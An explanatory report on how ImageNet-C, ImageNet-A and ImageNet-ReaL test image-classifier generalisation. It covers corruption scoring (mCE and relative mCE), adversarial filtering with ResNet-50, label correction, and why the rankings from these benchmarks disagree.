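# What ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-ReaL each measure about generalisation, and why their scores often disagree

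## What does it mean to say that an image classifier generalises?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one category from a fixed list. For more than a decade, researchers have compared classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Since 2019 they have also used variants of ImageNet to test whether a good score holds up under harder conditions or with better labels. This report covers three of them. ImageNet-C contains the original test pictures degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions. ImageNet-A contains new photographs that a particular network got wrong. ImageNet-ReaL contains the original pictures with corrected labels.

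People cite ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-ReaL as evidence that a model "generalises better", but the three tests often rank models differently. This is largely because "generalises" covers several claims, and each test bears on a different one. The tests are still in use. For example, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on predicting when classifiers will fail, uses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A as its altered conditions and the ordinary ImageNet pictures as its clean reference.

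### ImageNet-1k and top-1 accuracy

The full ImageNet holds about 14 million pictures, but nearly everyone who refers to the ImageNet benchmark means ImageNet-1k, a smaller set made for a yearly competition and unchanged since 2012. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The classes range from tools and foods to 120 breeds of dog, and each image has exactly one label. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers used the validation images instead, and "ImageNet accuracy" almost always means accuracy on those 50,000.

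A classifier scores each of the 1,000 classes, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of test images on which that answer matches the label. A model that matches 40,000 of the 50,000 labels has a top-1 accuracy of 80%. Top-1 accuracy remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

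ImageNet's organisers typed the name of each class and its synonyms into image search engines, then paid online workers to check the results. The workers saw one proposed label and a grid of pictures, and ticked the pictures that contained such an object. They were told to ignore anything else in view. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that they never chose among the classes. A picture's label therefore records which search found it, and may not name the main object in it. Tsipras and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the images they examined contain objects from two or more classes.

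### New pictures, and pictures of a new kind

At a minimum, an image classifier should do well on pictures it has not seen, because one that has only memorised its training pictures is not useful. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) define this formally in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a picture and y is its label. The goal is to find the probability that a model f mislabels a new picture, meaning that f(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y) drawn from D. Since D is unknown, researchers draw a test set S from it, keep S out of training, and use the error rate on S as an estimate.

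In this narrow sense, to generalise is to do as well on new pictures from the same source. Recht and colleagues checked the assumption by building a second ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. They went back to the photo site Flickr, took pictures uploaded in a similar period and gave workers the same labelling task. If a model's error on the old set S differs from its error on the new set S′, there are three possible reasons, and the total difference is their sum:

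- The *adaptivity gap* is the error on S minus the error on D. Researchers tune and select models by their score on S, so S may flatter them.
- The *distribution gap* is the error on D minus the error on D′, the distribution behind the new set. The new pictures may simply be of a slightly different kind.
- The *generalisation gap* is the error on D′ minus the error on S′. This is the luck of the draw, and with 10,000 images it amounts to about one percentage point either way.

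The distribution gap is hard to avoid, even for people who try. Recht and colleagues call the original distribution "astonishingly hard" to replicate. Even ImageNet-1k's own training and validation pictures do not come from quite the same source, though it is useful to assume that they do. The organisers collected the validation pictures up to three years after the training pictures, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports differences between the two sets. The training pictures for "canoe" are mostly canoes, while the validation pictures are all kayaks. Of the 50 validation pictures for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires.

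Once the source changes on purpose, the claim gets bigger. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets at the test. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) writes it as a difference in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels between the training domain and the test domain. The joint distribution factors into two pieces:

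P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which pictures turn up, and P(Y | X) describes which label goes with a given picture. If only P(X) changes, statisticians call this *covariate shift*. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the training pictures, but P(Y | X) stays the same because a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat.

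The possible shifts are unlimited, and success under one does not guarantee success under another. A model that classifies cartoons accurately may misclassify photographs taken in fog. The claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model generalises to.

### Pixels, scenes and labels

A harder or fairer test than the ImageNet validation set can change three things: the pixels of a given scene, the choice of scenes, or the labels that count as correct. ImageNet-C changes the pixels, ImageNet-A changes the scenes, and ImageNet-ReaL changes the labels.

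ImageNet-C changes the pixels of the ImageNet validation images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 *common corruptions* to these images, each at five levels of severity. Common corruptions are degradations, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, that no adversary has tailored to a model.

ImageNet-A tests classifiers on new scenes. To build it, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used *adversarial filtering*, which meant downloading photographs from sites such as Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist and keeping only those that a standard network misclassified.

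ImageNet-ReaL changes the labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had human raters reassess the validation images and allowed an image to have several correct labels (*Are we done with ImageNet?*, 2020).

| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the pixels | the scenes | the labels that count as correct |
| What stays | scene and original label | one label per picture; classes from ImageNet-1k | every pixel of the pictures it keeps |
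| Images | 3.75 million (50,000 × 15 corruptions × 5 severities) | 7,500 | 46,837 of the original 50,000 |
| Classes | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Score | mean corruption error (mCE) | top-1 accuracy | ReaL accuracy |
| Better | lower | higher | higher |

The score row mixes different kinds of measure. *ReaL accuracy* is the share of images on which the model's top answer is among the labels the raters accepted, so it reads much like ordinary accuracy. *Mean corruption error* (mCE) compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network whose score is set at 100, so an mCE of 60 does not mean that the model got 60% of the images wrong.

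ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A are different kinds of distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift *synthetic* if it modifies existing images and *natural* if it uses only unmodified ones. ImageNet-C is synthetic and ImageNet-A is natural, although ImageNet-A's photographs were selected because a model misclassified them. Taori and colleagues put such adversarially filtered sets in their own category within the natural shifts. This vocabulary is still in use. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ImageNet-A as an "adversarial natural distribution shift".

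A synthetic shift is exactly specified, and every corrupted image has a clean original. If a model classifies the original correctly but gets the foggy version wrong, the fog caused the error. However, fog generated by an algorithm differs from real fog. A natural shift consists of unaltered photographs, with all the variation in lighting, viewpoint and background that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. These photographs have no clean versions for comparison, so when a model misclassifies one from ImageNet-A, we can only guess why.

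ImageNet-ReaL gives the existing ImageNet validation images new labels and adds no new images, so it is not a distribution shift. One could object, with some justification, that the formal definition above includes the labels, so relabelling changes P(Y | X). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this "annotation shift" in their field, where different hospitals may annotate the same scan by different rules. But the model's inputs are unchanged, and its ReaL accuracy can be calculated from saved predictions on the validation set without running it again. ReaL accuracy therefore cannot show how the model copes with unfamiliar pictures.

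ReaL is still relevant to generalisation because it helps check whether the original ImageNet score measured the right thing. Beyer and colleagues wanted to know whether rising ImageNet scores still reflected "meaningful generalization" or whether models had begun to fit the quirks of the labelling procedure.

### One desk, three tests

A photograph of a desk with an open laptop and a mouse might enter the validation set through a search for "computer mouse", and "computer mouse" would then be its only label. Kisel and colleagues reproduce a real picture from that class in which they count objects from at least 11 other classes, including laptop, notebook, desk and monitor.

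Given the same image, model L predicts "laptop" and model M predicts "computer mouse". Ordinary top-1 accuracy counts M as right and L as wrong, although a laptop is plainly visible in the image.

Under ReaL both are probably right, so Model L would gain a point for the same answer. Raters who see the candidate labels together would likely accept "mouse", "laptop" and "desk". They would likely accept "notebook" too, because ImageNet-1k has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers, which few people can tell apart.

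ImageNet-C makes 75 corrupted copies of the photograph. Suppose L answers "laptop" for every copy, while M answers "mouse" for the mildly corrupted copies but not for the severely corrupted ones. Most people would call L more robust, but M scores higher because ImageNet-C keeps the original label, "mouse", and marks all 75 of L's answers wrong. In the scores, this labelling fault looks exactly like a failure of robustness. Volkov and colleagues make the general point that test sets built from the original images inherit the faults of the original labels.

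The desk photograph could never appear in ImageNet-A, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected pictures that show a single class, and none of the 200 classes is a laptop, a notebook computer, a mouse or a desk. Suppose the owner of the desk instead photographs an envelope on wooden floorboards. "Envelope" is one of the 200 classes, but the picture qualifies only if the filtering network gets it wrong. It might well do so, since Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers come to associate wood with nails, because they learn to link the background of a training picture to its label along with the object. If model M has learned this association too, it answers "nail" and fails, while model L answers "envelope" and passes. Nobody could have predicted this from how the two models handled fog or the mouse.

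One image can't establish how well a classifier generalises. Benchmark scores average over thousands or millions of images, so chance effects on individual images may cancel out. Errors won't cancel out in this way if a whole family of models shares a bias, such as relying on backgrounds or predicting whichever object the ImageNet search terms favoured.

### The models that recur

Work on these tests often refers to two convolutional networks, *AlexNet* and *ResNet-50*. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across a picture and combines what they detect, layer by layer. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. ResNet-50, from 2015, has 50 layers with shortcut connections between them, and it became the field's standard model. Both also serve as *reference models*, which are fixed models used to build a test set or scale its score. AlexNet is used to scale scores on ImageNet-C,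 and ResNet-50 was used to filter the images for ImageNet-A.

*Vision transformers* do without convolutions. They cut a picture into patches and let every patch draw on information from all the others.

*Image-text models* such as CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with their captions. They usually rely on *web-scale training*, which means training on hundreds of millions or billions of loosely filtered images from the internet. To classify a picture, the model compares it with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and picks the closest match. This requires no training on ImageNet's labels, but the wording of the names affects the score.

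*Self-supervised models* such as DINO learn from pictures alone, without labels or captions. They output a list of numbers describing the picture, which must then be turned into a class. This is usually done with a *linear probe*, a simple linear classifier trained on the network's outputs while the network itself is kept frozen. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, instead classified pictures with DINOv3, a recent model in the DINO family, by looking up the 11 most similar ImageNet training images. The choice of method matters because a linear probe trained on ImageNet learns from ImageNet's labels, including their quirks, even when the underlying network has never been trained on labels. CLIP can classify pictures using only the class names, so it doesn't learn those quirks in this way.

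## What does ImageNet-C measure, and how is its score computed?

ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier still gives a picture its original label after an algorithm has degraded it. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
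| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the corruptions imitate effects found in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, and impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture, can come from bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards its subject. The five severities range from barely noticeable to what Hendrycks and Dietterich call "pulverizing". Where possible, the algorithms add some randomness, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture.

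### An average over corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich define *corruption robustness* as an average:

corruption robustness = E over c ~ C [ P over (x, y) ~ D ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Corruption robustness is the probability that a classifier f still assigns the correct label y to a picture x after a corruption c, drawn at random from a set C, is applied to it. Ideally, each corruption would be drawn as often as it occurs in the world. ImageNet-C weights all 15 types equally in its average, although changes in daylight surely affect photographs more often than frosted glass does.

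*Adversarial robustness* is about the worst case. An adversary may add any change δ to the pixels, provided that its size stays below a small budget b, and picks the one that does this particular classifier the most harm:

adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ < b of P over (x, y) ~ D ( f(x + δ) = y )

A good ImageNet-C score is no evidence that a model can withstand an attacker, because a classifier can do well on average and terribly in the worst case. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated the difference for a linear classifier on pictures the size of the tiny images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. If the classifier gets 99% of the noisy copies of a picture right, and a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 5.54 from the original, then there is a misclassified picture at a distance of only 0.23, more than 20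 times closer. Random noise almost never produces that picture, but an adversary who searches for it will find it. The neural networks that Ford and colleagues tested behaved much like the linear classifier.

The average is informative only if the corruptions are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow other distortions, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and any additional training set. They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The rule covers only corruptions that researchers add on purpose, but *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) points out that collections of real photographs already contain common corruptions. This matters a good deal for models trained on web-scale data.

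### From error rates to mCE

Let E(f, c, s) be the top-1 error of model f on corruption c at severity s, meaning 100% minus its top-1 accuracy. The *corruption error* (CE) adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so a model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on every corruption scores 50.

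Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a *relative* corruption error, which first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E_clean(f)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The average over the 15 corruption types is the *relative mCE*. It measures how much a model's error rate rises when images are corrupted, whereas mCE measures the error rate on the corrupted images.

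The two can disagree. Take one corruption and two invented models, P and Q, with errors averaged over the five severities:

| | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Increase (points) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 80 | 36.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Model P | 20 | 50 | 30 | 62.5 | 82.2 |
| Model Q | 30 | 54 | 24 | 67.5 | 65.8 |

P has the lower corruption error, at 50/80 against Q's 54/80, but Q has the lower relative corruption error, at 24/36.5 against P's 30/36.5. P is still the better choice for classifying corrupted pictures because it gets more of them right. Q's accuracy falls less between clean and corrupted pictures, but it was less accurate on the clean ones to begin with.

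Relative mCE is easy to misread for this reason. A program that answers "goldfish" to every picture is wrong 99.9% of the time on clean and corrupted images alike. Its mCE is very poor, about 129, but its relative mCE is a perfect 0. Relative mCE has a narrower use, which is to check whether a better mCE comes from anything besides better accuracy on clean images. In 2019, improvements in mCE came mostly from better clean accuracy. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, far better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative mCE was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two networks.

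A model with better clean accuracy can still have a worse mCE. VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network from 2014, had a clean error of 27.6%, while ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had 30.2%. But VGG-19's mCE was worse, at 88.9 against 84.7. It had the lower corruption error only on fog and brightness. About a third of the mCE gap came from pixelation, on which VGG-19's corruption error was 102 and ResNet-18's was 80. VGG-19's score above 100 means it made more mistakes than AlexNet on pixelated pictures, although AlexNet's clean error was nearly 16 points higher.

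### What dividing by AlexNet's error does

Some corruptions are harder than others, and dividing by a baseline model's error is meant to put them on one scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do, but the choice affects the result because it sets how much each corruption counts.

Corruption error is a model's error divided by AlexNet's, so an improvement counts for more on corruptions where AlexNet made fewer errors. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. If a new model classifies one more picture in a hundred correctly, its corruption error falls by 1/56.5, or 1.77 points, on brightness, but by only 1/92.3, or 1.08 points, on impulse noise. The brightness improvement therefore counts about 1.6 times as much. The imbalance is larger in relative mCE, which divides by the *increase* in AlexNet's error from clean to corrupted pictures.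 That increase was 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise, so the weights differ by a factor of almost four.

Weights like these can make mCE worse even when average accuracy improves. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested models on a version of CIFAR-10 with similar corruptions and used their own normally trained network as the baseline. *Adversarial training*, which means training on pictures altered to fool the model, raised average accuracy on the corrupted pictures from 77% to 81% but made mCE worse, from 100 to 108. The baseline's error was only about 5% on brightness and 10% on fog, while the adversarially trained model's was about 13% and 27%. Both of these corruption errors were therefore above 250, and they outweighed large improvements on noise and blur. AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C are much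 more even than this baseline's, so the effect is milder there, but it could still change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

### Why published scores may not be comparable

"ImageNet-C performance" in a paper may refer to mCE or to another measure. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, report both mCE and the plain average error. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* reports average accuracy on corrupted pictures and its ratio to clean accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, use the drop in accuracy, which they describe as the usual measure in industry. In the invented example above, P has higher accuracy under corruption (50% against 46%), but Q has a smaller drop and keeps more of its clean accuracy (66% against 62.5%).

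The pictures can differ too. The official ImageNet-C download consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. Many researchers instead generate the corruptions in memory as they run the model. A person can hardly see the difference, but some networks are very sensitive to it. Ford and colleagues trained a network on pictures with added Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It got 57% right when the pictures were generated in memory and 10% right on the downloaded files. It identified one noisy picture of a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but labelled the compressed version a submarine.

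Saving the corrupted images to files before testing can change the conclusion of an experiment. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27.2 points (from 40.3% to 67.5%) when the corruption was applied in memory, but by only 3.7 points (from 36.6% to 40.3%) on the saved files. Because of this result, Taori and colleagues treat saved and in-memory corruptions as separate tests.

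Smaller differences in test set-up and training code also affect the score. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues could not get all the corruption software to run, so their in-memory ImageNet results leave out motion blur, snow and frost. Fischer and Alemi, who note that slightly different pipelines are in use, took their data set-up and AlexNet's reference errors from Yin and colleagues. The usual mCE for ResNet-50 is 76.7, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, got 80.6 when they trained a ResNet-50 with a different codebase. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-18. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence unless both used the same images, baseline errors and formula.

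### Does simulated blur predict real blur?

ImageNet-C's corruptions are artificial, and they matter mostly as a stand-in for natural ones. Taori and colleagues doubted that robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this directly for blur by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collecting 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They then compared models' error rates on these photographs with their average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

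Several of the models were trained with *data augmentation*, which means altering the training pictures at random to give the model more variety. AugMix chains and blends simple edits such as shifts and colour changes. DeepAugment sends each picture through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been scrambled a little. These are some of the results from Hendrycks and colleagues:

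| Model | Error on simulated blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-50 first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-152, a deeper network | 58 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

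The models rank similarly in both columns, with the same model best on both simulated and real blur and the same model worst on both. Every change that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on the real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

Some of the improvement from augmentation seems to appear only on simulated blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on simulated blur by 20 points, but the error on real blur by only 7. The deeper network cut the error by 7 points on simulated blur and 4.4 on real blur. AugMix alone scores four points better than the deeper network on ImageNet-C's blurs, but the two are level on real blur.

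The test also has only 1,000 photographs, so chance alone can easily move an error rate by one or two points. The order of the four models between 54% and 55% is therefore not meaningful. People who upload blurry pictures may also photograph different things, and blur accounts for only four of the 15 corruption types.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers a plausible explanation for why augmentation gains shrink outside the simulation. Researchers can follow the rule against training on the test corruptions and still train a model on images that look very much like them. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture, for example, produces something that looks like motion blur. In the paper's first experiment, on CIFAR-10, augmentations built from shifts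 and other geometric edits helped a lot against motion blur, while those built from colour changes did not help at all.

Mintun and colleagues treated two edits as similar if, on average, they change a trained network's internal representation of a picture in similar ways. For each augmentation scheme, they then found the sampled edit closest to the test corruption. The closest edit is a better guide to error than the average one, because a few training examples of a corruption are enough for a network to handle it. They built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic edits and trained a model with each. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the distance to the closest edit predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

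If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, without looking at how any special augmentation performed on them. They also matched the difficulty, so a normally trained ResNet-50 had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. Then they tested the augmentations:

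| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on the new corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian is hardly better than standard training, while AugMix keeps more than half of its gain. Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline, so the new set is not simply harder. The result counts against noise-based training in particular. Broad augmentation did fairly well, since DeepAugment with AugMix still beat standard training by more than 9 points on corruptions that researchers chose because they were unfamiliar.

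Yin and colleagues explain part of the pattern by *frequency*. A picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns, in which high frequencies carry fine detail and low frequencies carry broad changes of light and dark. Random noise contains more high frequencies than ordinary photographs do, while fog and lost contrast mostly affect low frequencies. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely less on fine detail. This makes it more robust to noise and some kinds of blur, but more dependent on the broad patterns that fog disturbs. On ImageNet, noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it in fog from 57.2% to 47.4% and under changed contrast from 44.5% to 35.8%. The average over the 12 corruptions they tested still rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, so the average alone doesn't reveal these losses.

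Frequency alone cannot explain robustness to corruptions. Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 model on artificial noise with the same frequencies as fog. This should have helped with fog if only frequency mattered, but accuracy in the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%.

### Which real conditions the simulation covers

If gains carry over only between similar corruptions, the choice of corruptions largely determines what a score can predict. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 synthetic corruptions into six categories, according to whether training on one helped with another, and tested 21 models on each corruption. The models' results on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 within a category, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.10 across categories. Among test sets of equal size, those with corruptions from more categories also better predicted robustness to natural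 shifts. Seven of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types are noise or blur, so nearly half of the mCE comes from two kinds of damage.

This also suggests a way to settle the dispute between Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues. Mintun and colleagues point out that the two groups used different synthetic and real corruptions, so each could be right about the corruptions it used. Simulated blur looks a lot like real blur, but nothing in ImageNet-C looks like a new viewpoint or an unusual background.

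Cameras also produce changes that the usual digital edits leave out. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the lamps on or off and with varying sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They found that existing digital augmentations did not cover the resulting shifts. Adding such photographs to the training data made models more robust on both the new set and ImageNet-C. However, photographs of a screen still differ from photographs of a real scene, such as a dim street.

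For actual weather, the best comparison comes from a related task, semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of a picture. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on clear street scenes. They used those scenes with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions applied at severity 3, and real street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Average performance on the synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.759 with performance on the real ones, which supports using ImageNet-C's corruptions as a rough overall guide.

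Individual corruptions were much less dependable. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow very well, with a correlation of 0.867, even though the two look different to a person. Changed brightness was a poor guide to real night scenes, at 0.270, as was synthetic fog to real fog, at 0.349. Synthetic frost, which overlays a half-transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, at 0.680. These figures come from segmentation models and may not hold for classifiers, but they are a reason to be careful with ImageNet-C's labels, because a good "fog" score reflects performance on only one algorithm's fog.

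## What does ImageNet-A measure, if its pictures were chosen to defeat ResNet-50?

ImageNet-A measures how often a classifier is right about photographs that two trained ResNet-50s got badly wrong. The meaning of a score depends on how the photographs were filtered. They are not a random sample, so a score of 2% doesn't mean that a model would misclassify 98% of the photographs it is given in use.

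### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes so that any mistake among them would be egregious, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle. Labelling a Norwich terrier as a Norfolk terrier would be more excusable. The researchers also avoided classes that are rare, have changed since 2012 (such as "iPod"), often serve as a backdrop (such as "valley") or overlap with others.

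The candidate photographs for ImageNet-A came from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and were matched to classes by the labels and tags users had given them. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because some classes would have had no pictures left after the first round of filtering.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs using two ResNet-50s. One had been trained on ImageNet-1k and then again on the 200 classes alone. The other had been trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the filter used only its outputs for those 200 classes. The networks classified ten crops of each photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted the photograph if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This rule is stricter than only requiring ResNet-50 to be wrong, because it also removes photographs that the networks almost classified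 correctly.

Some mistakes were very common, such as the confusion of Persian cats with lynxes, so the next step kept at most 15 pictures per confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then went through this shortlist by hand and picked clear pictures of a single class. They ended up with 7,500. For dragonflies, the numbers fell like this:

| Step | Dragonfly pictures left |
|---|---|
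| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| At most 15 per confusion | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

The filter removed 89% of the dragonflies, so most of them were easy for ResNet-50. The third row also shows that the mistakes were varied, because a shortlist of 1,452 pictures with at most 15 per confusion must include at least 97 different wrong answers.

About one in a thousand downloaded pictures reached the final set. That fraction depended partly on how much time the students had, since they could have picked hundreds more dragonfly pictures, so it doesn't show how rare such failures are. Because ImageNet-A doesn't show how often pictures like these turn up, it can't be used to work out a model's error rate in ordinary use.

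### Hard for networks, mostly clear to people

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students, who knew the class list by heart, would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested people more formally on a harder subset. They cropped the pictures so that the object filled a normal share of the frame, and kept 3,286 that a ResNet-50 still got wrong. Of four volunteers, two failed to reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and dropped out. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 pictures from the subset, and for 92% of those pictures at least one of them was right. The best network in the comparison, a version of the convolutional network EfficientNet-B7, scored 49.6% on the whole subset. In 2021, people made mistakes on these pictures but were well ahead of networks trained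 on ImageNet.

To check how far the pictures are from ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues used the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). A network called Inception turns every picture into a list of numbers. For each set of pictures, one then calculates the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If two sets have the same average and covariance, the FID between them is 0. ImageNet's validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is 50.40 from the validation set. That is a large shift, but FID doesn't show what has shifted. Some of the distance may come from the mix of classes, since ImageNet-A has 200 and the validation set has 1,000.

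Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and describe several kinds of failure:

- Networks stretch a visual idea too far. They may answer "sundial" when they see metal, or "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) when they see thin radiating lines.
- They rely too much on colour and texture, as in some of the dragonfly pictures.
- They link backgrounds to classes, as with wood and nails, so they may answer "shovel" for snow or "hummingbird" for a hummingbird feeder.
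- Their answers jump about between similar pictures. For a swimming alligator, the answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

This list comes from looking at pictures, not from an experiment, and it includes no counts. It is a good source of hypotheses, some of which other researchers later tested.

### Scoring over 200 classes

To calculate top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A, the evaluator considers only 200 of a model's 1,000 outputs and takes the highest as its answer. Suppose a model gives its highest score for the photograph of an envelope to "desk", which isn't one of the 200 classes. The evaluator then uses the model's top choice among the 200, which may be "envelope". Restricting the classes can raise a model's accuracy but not lower it, because it removes only wrong answers. A random guess among the 200 is right 0.5% of the time.

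The right baseline for an ImageNet-A score is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, which is 90% or more for typical classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76% on the ImageNet validation images comes from choosing among 1,000 classes. Its ImageNet-A score of about 2% is 74 points below that figure, but nearly 90 points below the 200-class baseline.

### What the filter does to a ranking

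A filter of this kind can separate two models that are equally good. Take 10,000 photographs and two invented models, R and T, each right on 76% of them. T is right on 20% of the photographs that R gets wrong:

| | T right | T wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R right | 7,120 | 480 | 7,600 |
| R wrong | 480 | 1,920 | 2,400 |
| Total | 7,600 | 2,400 | 10,000 |

If R is the filter, the new test set is the 2,400 pictures in the second row, where R scores 0% and T scores 480/2,400, or 20%. If T is the filter, the test set is the second column and the two scores swap, so the whole difference between them comes from the choice of filter.

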